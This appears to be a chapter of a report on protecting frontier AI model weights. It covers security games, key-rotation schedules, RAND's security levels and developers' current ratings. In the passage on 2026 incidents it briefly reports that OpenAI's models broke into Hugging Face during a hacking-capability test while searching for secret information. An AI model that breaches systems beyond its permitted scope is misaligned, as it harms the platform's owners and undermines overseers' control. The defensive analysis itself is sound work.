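Suppose a thief can target either the checkpoint store, where a theft would cost the operator $100 million, or the code repository, where it would cost $60 million. A team of analysts can watch only one each night, and it stops any theft from the one it watches. If 80 per cent of past thieves targeted checkpoints and future thieves do the same, watching the store every night gives the lowest expected loss, 0.2 × $60 million = $12 million per attempted theft. But a thief who notices the pattern will target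 the repository, and the operator will lose $60 million, five times the expected loss.

### One team and two targets

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a strategy, then the attacker observes it and chooses the most rewarding response. The defender can use a pure strategy, which is one fixed assignment of resources to targets, or a mixed strategy, which gives each possible assignment a probability (*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, 2020).

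Let *p* be the probability that the team watches the checkpoint store on a given night, and assume that the thief gains whatever the operator loses. The thief's expected gains, in millions of dollars, are

checkpoint store: 100 × (1 − *p*)

code repository: 60 × *p*

The thief picks the target with the larger gain. Raising *p* lowers the gain from the store and increases the gain from the repository, so the operator does best when the two gains are equal, at *p* = 0.625.

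| How the team divides its nights | Thief's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always the store | Repository | $60 million |
| Always the repository | Store | $100 million |
| Half and half | Store | $50 million |
| 62.5% store, 37.5% repository | Either | $37.5 million |

The same calculation applies to a defence that an operator can split between places, such as checking a random 62.5 per cent of copy requests at the store and 37.5 per cent of those at the repository.

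The thief can know these percentages, but must not know tonight's assignment. A thief who has seen the rota always goes to the unwatched target, which raises the expected loss to 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 100 = $75 million, more than if the store were watched every night. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains why, in general, randomising doesn't help against an attacker who sees each draw. The defender's result is then an average of the results of fixed defences, which can't be better than the best of them.

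In this example, the random rota beats the fixed one if the thief has less than a 60 per cent chance of seeing the night's assignment. The operator should therefore have a computer draw the assignment shortly before each shift and tell only the people on duty. The assignment is harder to hide from insiders, who may be on the team.

### An intruder somewhere inside

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies a similar game on an attack graph. The intruder is already inside the network, but the defender doesn't know where, so the defender treats every node except the targets as an equally likely starting point. The defender chooses a fixed number of nodes to protect, and sensors there catch anyone who enters. The intruder solves a Markov decision process (MDP) and can choose again at every node, whereas in an earlier version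 of the game it had to choose a whole path in advance.

The defender returns at random times to check the network and place its protections again, and the intruder moves in between. If the intruder takes *λ* steps per unit of time on average and the defender returns *μ* times, the chance that the intruder completes *n* steps before the next visit is

(*λ* ÷ (*λ* + *μ*))ⁿ

Kouam and Rass set *λ* to 2 and *μ* to 1, so an intruder completes two steps 44 per cent of the time and five steps 13 per cent of the time. Doubling the frequency of the defender's visits would cut these figures to 25 and 3 per cent. More frequent visits therefore reduce the intruder's chance of success by a larger proportion when more steps remain.

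The best placement can depend on what the intruder knows:

- **Full knowledge.** The intruder sees which nodes are protected and takes the best open path. The defender chooses the placement that leaves the intruder the lowest chance of success.
- **No knowledge.** The intruder assumes that every node is equally likely to be protected and plans accordingly. The defender works out that plan and places its sensors to intercept it.
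- **Partial knowledge.** The intruder has beliefs about the defence, which the defender has influenced with planted clues such as deliberate leaks. The defender can't see these beliefs, so it simulates many possible ones and picks the placement that works best on average.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Two short routes to the target, through nodes B and C, each give the intruder a 0.80 chance of success, and a longer route gives 0.35. The defender can protect one node. An intruder with full knowledge succeeds with probability 0.80 whichever node that is. If false clues suggest that B is the likelier to be guarded, the intruder should take C, and a defender waiting there cuts the chance to zero. (In the paper, the intruder takes the route that seems better guarded, which contradicts its own formula, but swapping the two nodes repairs the argument.)

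A defender that tosses a coin between B and C would cut the chance to 0.40 without deceiving anyone. Kouam and Rass rule this out because they think companies find random decisions hard to carry out. Their full-knowledge results therefore overstate the danger to an operator that is willing to randomise.

They compared their placements with two simple rules, protecting nodes on the shortest path to a target and protecting nodes at random. With five protected nodes, the intruder's chances of success were:

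| Network | Size of attack graph | Shortest-path rule | Optimised placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100, a mobile robot for moving goods | 16 nodes, 24 links | 0.167 | 0.025 |
| Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application | 33 nodes, 57 links | 0.275 | 0.09 |

On MiR100, the intruder succeeded about twice as often against random placement as against the optimised placement, averaged over different numbers of protected nodes. The optimised placement also beat both rules on MARA, a robot arm with a nine-node graph.

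The intruder's knowledge made no difference on MiR100, because most routes there pass through a few bottlenecks. When the defender could protect only one node, even the shortest-path rule picked the right one. Unguard has four largely separate kinds of route and no single bottleneck, so the best placement changed with the intruder's knowledge. One of its most valuable nodes was a database that two of the routes share. An operator should therefore look for bottlenecks first. If every path to the checkpoints runs through one login server, the operator can protect that server without solving a game.

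The two rules are weak baselines, though. Kouam and Rass didn't test a rule based on how many shortest paths run through each node, a standard measure of bottlenecks, although they calculated this number for certain MiR100 nodes. Three of the four nodes for which they report it are in their optimal set of five. The Unguard result also depends on a graph drawn by one AI hacking agent, and Kouam and Rass note that other agents draw different graphs.

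Their defender never learns from alerts, and its sensors never miss. In a partially observable model of the kind used for CAGE-2, the defender learns from unreliable alerts, but the attacker follows a script. An operator facing a capable intruder would want a model in which the defender learns this way and the attacker responds to the defence.

### How often to rotate keys and rebuild machines

Sensors are little help against an intruder who leaves no trace, but an operator can still reset whatever the intruder may control. FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) introduced in a paper of that name, is about when to do this. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a server. Either can take it at any time by paying a fixed cost, and neither knows who holds it until they move. Each player's score is

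share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

Suppose an operator resets a password every seven days and a thief steals it every 28 days, with neither knowing the other's timing. Each theft gives the thief access for half a week on average, so the thief has a working password one-eighth of the time.

A defender who resets often enough can make the attack unprofitable. If a break-in costs the thief $50,000 and access is worth $5,000 a day, the thief needs ten days of access to break even. A thief who strikes at a random moment between two resets has access for half the interval on average, so the attack loses money if resets are less than 20 days apart. A thief who can tell when a reset has happened will strike immediately afterwards and have access for the whole interval, so the defender has to reset more often than every ten days.

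Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply this to a company with 10,000 keys. They assume that one attack costs $10,000 and captures every key, and that each key is worth $4 a year to the thief. The thief breaks even after

10,000 ÷ (10,000 × 4) = 0.25 years

The company should therefore rotate its keys at least every three months, or every six if the thief can't tell when. At $1 per rotation, hiding the timing cuts the annual cost per key from $4 to $2. The inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If each key were worth $400 a year to the thief, the three-month interval would shrink to 22 hours. A state that wants frontier weights at almost any price may never stop attacking.

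When an operator can't reset that often, regular intervals are dangerous. A thief who knows the interval and the time of the last reset can break in right after each reset and keep control nearly all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend drawing random intervals from an exponential distribution, so that knowing the time since the last reset doesn't help the thief predict the next. Bowers and colleagues therefore call the common 90-day password rule a poor strategy. However, regular intervals with a random starting date work better than irregular ones against a thief who gets no information about the timing of resets.

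The operator can also raise the cost of an attack or lower the cost of a reset. Splitting a key among three servers, so that a thief has to break into all of them, roughly triples the cost of an attack and the longest interval between resets that still deters it. Login servers that run as virtual machines are good candidates for frequent resets, because rebuilding one from a clean copy takes minutes. For the invented cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a half-hour pause to reinstall every server's software would cost $100,000, if it began just after a checkpoint. Twelve such pauses in a 90-day run would cost $1.2 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the cost of the run, but they wouldn't remove malicious firmware.

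FlipIt describes a contest for lasting control, which van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from "a one-time mission". Rotating the key doesn't help once a thief has copied both the weights and the key that decrypts them. But resets can still interrupt a slow theft. If each weekly reset removed the thief's access, the 18.5-day copy in the earlier examples would take at least three break-ins.

The basic game also has only one resource. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) extends it to many resources, limits how often each side can move, and gives an algorithm for finding a nearly optimal schedule for the defender. This version is closer to an operator's problem of deciding which machines to reset most often.

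### When the attacker differs from the model

All of these games require an assumption about what the attacker wants. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) takes the payoffs for placing detectors in a cloud system from CVSS scores and treats the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. But a CVSS score describes a flaw, and two thieves who exploit the same flaw may want different things.

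Suppose the thief in the two-target game works for a rival that values the code as highly as the checkpoints. If the operator knows this, it can watch the store on just 51 per cent of nights and the thief will still slightly prefer the repository. The operator's expected loss then falls from $37.5 million to $30.6 million. But if the operator is wrong and the thief values the targets as the operator does, the thief goes to the store and the expected loss rises to $49 million.

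The plan also depends on the operator's commitment to its percentages. An operator who expected a theft from the repository would be tempted to watch it every night, but a thief who noticed would switch to the store. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual answer, that a defender can build a reputation for keeping to its percentages. However, an outsider who attacks one 90-day run may never see enough of the rota to learn those percentages.

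In a robust version of the game, the operator chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is the original 62.5 per cent rota, which limits the expected loss to $37.5 million whatever the thief prefers. In a Bayesian version, the operator assigns a probability to each type of thief and minimises the average loss. If the operator is 80 per cent sure that the thief works for the rival, the 51 per cent rota is better, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 30.6 + 0.2 × 49 = $34.3 million. If the operator is less than 62.5 per cent sure, the original rota has the lower expected loss.

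The computation needed to solve a Bayesian game grows quickly with the game's size. The most direct method considers every combination of targets that the different types of attacker might choose. With ten targets and six types, there are a million (10⁶) combinations, and each needs its own optimisation. Specialised algorithms skip many of the combinations, but none is fast in every case.

The sensor-placement game also takes a lot of computation to solve. Kouam and Rass note that the full-knowledge version is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For the version with no knowledge, they check every placement. There are 98,280 ways to choose five of Unguard's 28 non-target nodes, but about eight trillion ways to choose five of 1,000. With partial knowledge, their formula requires 738 simulated beliefs to estimate one placement's result to within 0.05 with 95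 per cent confidence, and halving the error takes four times as many. Grouping identical servers would shrink this problem too.

Attackers may also choose badly. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) considers an attacker who sometimes responds to the defence and sometimes sticks to a habit, and concludes that the standard Stackelberg strategy no longer suits the defender. Against a thief who always goes for checkpoints, a defender loses $37.5 million on average with the 62.5 per cent rota, but nothing by watching the store every night. Quantal-response models give the attacker some probability of choosing a worse option, but few operators have seen enough thefts to estimate it.

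If two thieves strike both targets on the same night, randomising is no longer the better choice. The 62.5 per cent rota then loses $75 million on average, while watching the store every night loses $60 million. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that in many games with a single attack, the best strategy against an attacker who can observe the defence also works against one who can't. This is often not true when there are several attacks at once, so the operator has to estimate how likely the attacker is to be observing the defence.

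A cluster may also have several defenders, as when a developer rents it from a cloud provider in someone else's building. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) argues that planning for the worst case suits such games poorly, because each defender has a different worst case. The developer may fear theft of the model weights most, while the building's owner fears a ruined cooling system. A thief can exploit any weakness that each expects the other to fix.

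## Building to a target security level

An operator can choose the most capable attacker it wants to withstand and put in place every defence needed to do so, rather than ranking defences one by one. The best-known targets of this kind are RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match its attacker classes OC1 to OC5. A shared target also helps when a developer, a cloud provider and a building's owner each control part of a cluster, because each can see what it has to deliver.

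### Why the last open route matters most

RAND argues that different categories of attack are often independent paths to the weights. Spending more on fixing software flaws therefore doesn't make up for weak physical security or a bribed engineer. A cluster with excellent defences can still lose its weights through one forgotten copy on a less secure server.

Suppose there are ten independent routes to a cluster's weights. An attacker has a 60 per cent chance of success on each open route and none on a closed one, and closing a route costs $4 million a year. The operator faces a 5 per cent annual chance of a serious attempt and would lose $2 billion in a theft, so an attacker who always succeeded would cost it an expected $100 million a year. If *m* routes are open and the attacker tries them all, the expected annual loss in millions of dollars is

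100 × (1 − 0.4ᵐ)

An opportunist who tries one of the ten routes at random and then gives up causes an expected loss of only 6 × *m*. The table adds the cost of the defences to the expected loss, in millions of dollars a year:

| Routes closed | Cost of defences | Total against an opportunist | Total against a persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 119 |
| 8 | 32 | 44 | 116 |
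| 9 | 36 | 42 | 96 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Closing each route costs $4 million. Against the opportunist, each closure saves $6 million, so the operator gains even if it stops halfway. Against the persistent attacker, the first closure saves about $16,000 and the last saves $60 million. An operator facing the persistent attacker would therefore never start if it required each closure to save more than it cost, and if it ran out of money after closing eight routes, it would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

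Real defences never close a route completely. If each of the ten "closed" routes still gives the attacker a 5 per cent chance, an attacker who tries them all succeeds 40 per cent of the time. To keep the overall chance below *P* across *n* routes, the operator has to keep the chance on each one below

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

With ten routes and an overall chance of 10 per cent, the chance per route is about 1 per cent. RAND defines its levels cautiously, saying that a system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most operations of the matching class and that one at SL5 could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so.

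### What each level adds

For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system would need. RAND generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with its experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. These are some of the main additions:

| Level | Protection of the weights | Other measures |
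|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic encryption, access controls and an access log | Multifactor login, regular updates, commercial security tools, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Storage only on servers, managed encryption keys, monitoring of every copy | Hardware keys for sensitive actions, guarded data centres, outside security tests, checks on suppliers |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices, access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people | Insider-threat programme, decoys, searches for hidden devices, elite outside teams that attack the system |
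| SL4 | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing | Strict lists of permitted software, occasional integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formal verification of key hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers, protection for executives |

SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of ordinary good practice. RAND advises organisations at SL1 to use existing products, because tools they build themselves are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. At SL2 the main task is to leave no blind spots. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

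From SL3 upwards, the operator assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. At SL4 it also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may change how it builds its data centres.

RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer fails 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them fail is 4 per cent with two layers, 0.16 per cent with four and 0.0003 per cent with eight. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a stolen administrator account shared by every layer defeats them all at once, those figures become 5, 1.2 and 1 per cent, and the last four layers add almost nothing. An operator with such a shared account should remove it before buying more layers.

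Some of RAND's measures have no use in a cluster that only trains, because they protect servers that answer customers. Examples are limits on the number of queries per account and, at SL5, answers that always take the same time to compute. Other measures are harder to apply to training. At SL3, authorised users can reach the weights only through a narrow software interface, but a training program has to read and rewrite all the weights at every step. The operator would have to treat the training program as the interface and strictly control who can change it.

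### Measures that take years

RAND generally recommends completing one security level before investing in the next, because each level costs much more than the last. It makes an exception for organisations that have to climb several levels within a few years, which may need to start slow measures early. Suppose an operator wants to reach SL4 in 36 months, and needs 12 months to finish SL3 and 30 months to redesign its data centre. Doing one after the other would take 42 months, so the redesign has to begin by month six, before SL3 is complete.

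In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It didn't think off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It left out measures that depended on new research, but several of those it included still had to be developed. One was a device similar to a hardware security module, which uses secret keys without releasing them, but with an interface designed for machine learning. Even confidential computing, an SL4 measure, wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

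Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry that wants to make SL5 an option for US developers. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) set a target of three years. She argued that SL5 requires radically simpler systems and joint work by industry and government. She also doubted that AI companies could simply copy the government's methods, because security clearances take too long, extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

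RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether access to the weights has to be cut to the low tens of people.

Experts disagreed just as strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Disruption is less of a concern for a cluster that only trains models, because it has little to send out.

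### Levels in developers' policies

RAND wrote its levels partly for developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. Such policies call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. According to RAND, they often named the attackers that a model should be safe from but didn't yet set out concrete security measures.

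Anthropic has since gone further in naming a target. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version requires protection against insiders. He writes that it also recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, and that it names RAND's SL4. If followed, this would mean even the chief executive couldn't copy the weights without someone else's approval.

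Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, starting with its *Risk Report* (2026) in February. The second followed in August, and a security blog post, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic's current protections, which it calls ASL-3, are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers.

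ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but RAND's SL3 covers all insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 exempts sophisticated ones. How much this exemption matters depends on who counts as sophisticated. If the term includes everyone who can already reach machines that process the weights, the exemption applies to the people best placed to steal the weights.

The August report lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
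- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of permitted programs
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud data can be stored
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- network segmentation
- central monitoring that looks for anomalies
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations

Anthropic's ten controls span several RAND security levels (SLs). Hardware keys first appear at SL2, approval by several people at SL3, and strict lists of permitted software at SL4. A developer can therefore have some SL4 measures while falling short of SL3. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the controls and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell which are incomplete.

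Anthropic expects the task to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also points out that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation more difficult.

### The Financial Times ratings

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The Greek news outlet Protothema attributes this information to two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

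Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). She said improving would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what staff can see. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the government should require AI companies to do more.

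Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic's rating is also consistent with what the company wrote about state attackers in its August report.

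In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She called this her own estimate, and the news accounts don't explain how the later assessors reached their ratings, so comparing her estimate with their ratings can't show how much security improved in between.

The label "slightly below SL3" gives limited information about a developer's security, because the risk depends on which measures are missing. A developer that lacks only decoys may be almost as safe as one that fully meets SL3, but one that lacks an effective insider-threat programme may leave a route open to a whole group of attackers. An operator that uses levels should therefore record the missing measures and the routes they leave open, as well as the overall rating.

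### A level 5 design for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, presents a design for an SL5 facility that runs finished models. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. The design depends on three main techniques:

- **Partitioning** divides the system into parts that can exchange only specified information. The part that receives requests, for example, needn't have any access to the weights.
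- **Data diodes** are hardware links that carry data in one direction only. If one end has only a light source and the other only a light sensor, nothing can travel back.
- **Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a component follows its specification. Ordinary tests cover only the cases that engineers try, but a proof can cover every case that the specification allows. RAND uses it for the rules by which the partitions communicate.

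RAND says that operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies. Its 2024 verdict was seemingly the opposite, but the new design gives up much ordinary usefulness, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim has yet to be tested by attacks on a working facility.

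A training cluster couldn't work under these restrictions, because its accelerators have to exchange gradients at every step. If a diode separated two groups of accelerators, only one group would receive the other's gradients, and their copies of the weights would diverge.

A diode at the edge of the cluster is more realistic. At 10 gigabits per second, 100 terabytes of training data would arrive in about 22 hours. But measurements and crash reports also have to come out, because engineers need them to keep the training run working.

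The need to keep software fixed is an even bigger obstacle. An inference facility can run the same program for months, but the training team in the earlier example changed shared code 50 times a day. Any change to a verified component would require someone to check or redo its proof. Hardware in large clusters also fails daily, so technicians need regular access to the machines.

Small parts of a training cluster that rarely change could still use the same techniques. An operator could formally verify the device that signs checkpoints, or send logs through a data diode to a separate store, so that an intruder in the cluster would have no network route to alter the stored logs.

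### What existing standards leave out

An operator aiming for a security level also needs someone to check whether it has reached that level, and auditors usually work from published standards. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre where one owner trains frontier models for itself. The standards included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two NIST lists of controls (SP 800-53 and SP 800-171) and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The foundation found much of their content useful, but none of them was written for training clusters.

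It identified six gaps:

- **Traffic.** The standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a site, while most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators, where there are often no points at which to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** An intruder who takes over the BMCs, the scheduler or the network's controls can spread through the whole cluster.
- **Hardware and firmware.** The cluster has to trust many extra devices, and buyers can demand little from the few companies that make them.
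- **Checkpoints.** The standards say too little about controlling access to checkpoints and keeping them intact.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the data, and stopping an attack can mean losing expensive computing time.
- **Physical security.** The standards rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment, such as radio emissions, except in classified buildings.

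RAND's levels close some of these gaps. For example, SL4 includes protection against the simplest attacks that use leaked signals. But some of RAND's requirements rely on existing standards, such as SL3's requirement for the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent. An operator could pass an audit of those measures and still be unable to see what an intruder was doing on the accelerator network.

For now, the foundation suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems rather than an entirely new standard, and recording where a training cluster needs a substitute. For example, if a control requires inspection of internal traffic, the operator might instead decide in advance which servers may communicate and raise an alarm at any other connection. The foundation also wants operators to give the management network their strictest protection, and to agree on terms and response plans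 for events such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning. NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers many of the same dangers but doesn't set security levels.

### Levels or marginal benefit

The case for building to a target security level is strongest where the attacker is persistent and theft is irreversible. The operator also does not have to estimate how likely a theft is, although RAND's experts had to make similar judgements when they scored the attack vectors.

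It is also easier for outsiders to check a developer against a security level than against a private ranking of defences. This matters because a developer doesn't bear all the damage from a theft and may spend too little on security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of US security rules, from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such rules work less well if leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement are weak.

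The researchers then compared four ways to govern AI security. Government regulators could require protection against state attackers and use government hackers to test it, but this would burden companies most. Self-regulation would burden them least and probably achieve the least security. Industry certification and approval for federal contracts fall in between. These are expert judgements, since none of the four has been tried on frontier developers in the form the researchers describe.

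A required list can also distract an operator from dangers the list omits. RAND acknowledges this weakness in prescriptive frameworks and says that its benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong in a level than about which contribute most to security, so an operator that can afford only half of SL3's measures this year gets little help in choosing among them.

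Ranking security measures by benefit per dollar tends to postpone the slow and expensive ones. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work for the whole field, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, but neither was among the six most cost-effective areas. The top three of those were a library of security resources, specifications for testing by simulated attackers, and plans for responding to incidents. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells simulated-attack tests.

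These rankings are for the field rather than one cluster, but an operator could face the same choice. If it always bought the best-value defences first, it might not have started on the hardware by the year it needed SL4.

An operator can sensibly choose its target level based on the attacker it needs to stop, and use marginal benefit to decide the order of work. It starts measures that take a long time early enough to meet its deadline, then ranks the rest by how much they reduce the risk from attackers it already faces, since even partial progress helps against opportunists. If it can't afford the whole level everywhere, it can keep the weights in fewer places and protect those fully. In the ten-route example, removing a forgotten copy of the weights might eliminate two routes for much less than the $8 million a year it would cost to guard those routes.

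Security levels help less with tampering and disruption, because RAND designed them only to protect against theft. A cluster at SL5 could still lose a month to a failed cooling pump if there is no spare. To decide whether to stock one, the operator has to estimate the expected cost of a pump failure and compare it with the price of a spare.

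## Where these methods fail for AI training facilities

Most ranking methods suit organisations that face many moderately skilled attackers, have past losses to learn from and can recover from a break-in. A frontier training cluster may face a state, has almost no record of past thefts and can't recover stolen weights. Its machines also fail constantly and are nearly all alike, which makes the calculations less reliable.

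### The same budget against a state

In the earlier budget example, two routes led to a checkpoint store, and the best affordable pair of defences cut the chance of theft from 0.136 to 0.018. That attacker had modest skill. A state might get through the staff login with probability 0.90 and the management network with probability 0.60, and then copy the checkpoint with probability 0.90. The value of 0.90 for the login is in line with RAND's top score, a chance above 80 per cent, which it gives OC5 attackers for deceiving staff. Before the operator buys anything, the risk is

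1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.90) × (1 − 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.91

The defences also work less well against a state. Assume A (stronger staff logins) now cuts the attacker's chance of success at its step by 20 per cent instead of 80, B (isolating the management network) by 30 instead of 90, and C (a second person's approval for bulk copies) by 30 instead of 70.

| Portfolio | Cost | Remaining risk, original attacker | Remaining risk, state |
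|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.136 | 0.91 |
| A | 4 | 0.059 | 0.84 |
| B | 5 | 0.104 | 0.88 |
| C | 6 | 0.042 | 0.73 |
| A and B | 9 | 0.024 | 0.78 |
| A and C | 10 | 0.018 | 0.66 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 0.007 | 0.60 |

Against the original attacker, A was the best single purchase, reducing the risk by 0.019 per unit of cost compared with 0.016 for C. Against the state, A's figure is still 0.019 but C's rises to 0.030, so an operator buying one defence at a time should start with C.

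A ranking by marginal benefit also doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed once the defences are in place. With A and C, the state still succeeds about two times in three. Yet the pair looks like a better purchase against the state than against the original attacker, because it reduces the state's chance of success by 0.25 and the original attacker's by only 0.12.

The operator can avoid this problem by first deciding how much risk it will accept, then identifying which defences could achieve that level. To reduce the state's chance of success to 10 per cent without improving either entry step, the operator would have to cut the chance of copying from 0.90 to about 0.07. Requiring a second person's approval is unlikely to do that, because a state may deceive or recruit that person too. Gekker and colleagues favour hardware modules that physically enforce weight protection, partly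 because they would leave top-tier attackers far fewer places to attack. But training changes the weights at every step, so such a module would probably suit a finished model better than one still in training.

Removing a route is more practical during the run. If the operator cuts every connection between the management network and the checkpoint store, A and C leave a risk of 0.45 instead of 0.66. That is still far too high for most developers, but no purchase in the table brings the risk nearly that low.

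### An attacker with one target

Some models make attackers look weak by spreading them thinly. In the simulator that Huff and colleagues used to learn mitigation portfolios, an attacker's budget for each target is

100 × operators ÷ targets per month

A group with ten operators and 1,000 targets a month has 0.01 operators per target, which gives it a budget of one unit. That is reasonable for a gang that attacks whoever is easiest, but RAND describes OC5 operations as the work of dedicated teams that tailor their research to each target. If the same ten operators spent the month on a single developer, their budget would be 1,000 units. A team of 1,000, the size RAND gives for OC5, would have 100,000 units.

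States have enough staff to try to steal model weights. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A team of 1,000 would be about 0.6 per cent of them. An operator therefore learns little from the size of a state's workforce, and has to judge how badly the state wants the operator's weights.

Huff and colleagues tested attacker budgets of 50, 100 and 150 units, all far below the 1,000 units of ten focused operators. The defender won 4.7, 2.6 and 0.7 per cent of the simulated episodes, respectively. The learned policy spent 86 per cent of the defender's budget against the weakest attackers, 75 per cent against the middle group and only 40 per cent against the strongest. Changing the defender's budget by the same amounts had about as much effect as changing the attacker's, with win rates from 0.4 to 4.8 per cent, although Huff and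 colleagues call the attacker's budget the dominant factor.

An operator using such a simulator should set the number of targets to the number of organisations with something comparable to steal. If ten developers have weights that a state would want, the state's team divides its time among at most ten targets. The operator should also run the simulation with the whole team attacking only the operator's cluster, and reject any policy under which spending falls when the attacker is stronger.

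### No thefts to count

Insurers estimate the chance of a fire from thousands of past fires, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks don't show how often attackers break into training clusters.

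Several incidents from 2026 look relevant but do not supply the missing data. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that the models were looking for secret information to use in the test. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports a sharp rise in the theft of AI accounts and computing power. Sellers on underground markets offer access to leading models at discounts of up to 97 per cent, and some groups install their own models on servers they have broken into. These thieves gain the use of a model or a machine, but not the developer's weights.

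Distillation can also be confused with weight theft. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* reports that senior US officials described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as stealing, although distillation copies abilities rather than weights. An operator that counted such cases as weight theft would overestimate how often weight theft, its worst event, occurs.

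A clean record doesn't prove that the risk is small, either. If the chance of theft is *p* for each developer in each year, and *n* independent developer-years pass without one, the highest value of *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

Ten developers over three years make 30 developer-years, so *p* could be as high as 9.5 per cent. If only one theft in five becomes public, the limit rises to about 48 per cent. Even if every theft became public, it would take about 3,000 developer-years without one to show that *p* is below 0.1 per cent. RAND says that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, so a lack of known thefts in recent years is especially weak evidence.

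An operator can still estimate other parts of the problem. It knows what its defences cost and can work out what a theft would do to its business. It can also hire a team to attack the cluster. If the team fails in all ten of ten independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 26 per cent. This limit applies only to attackers with similar skills, and few companies can hire a team with a state's tools.

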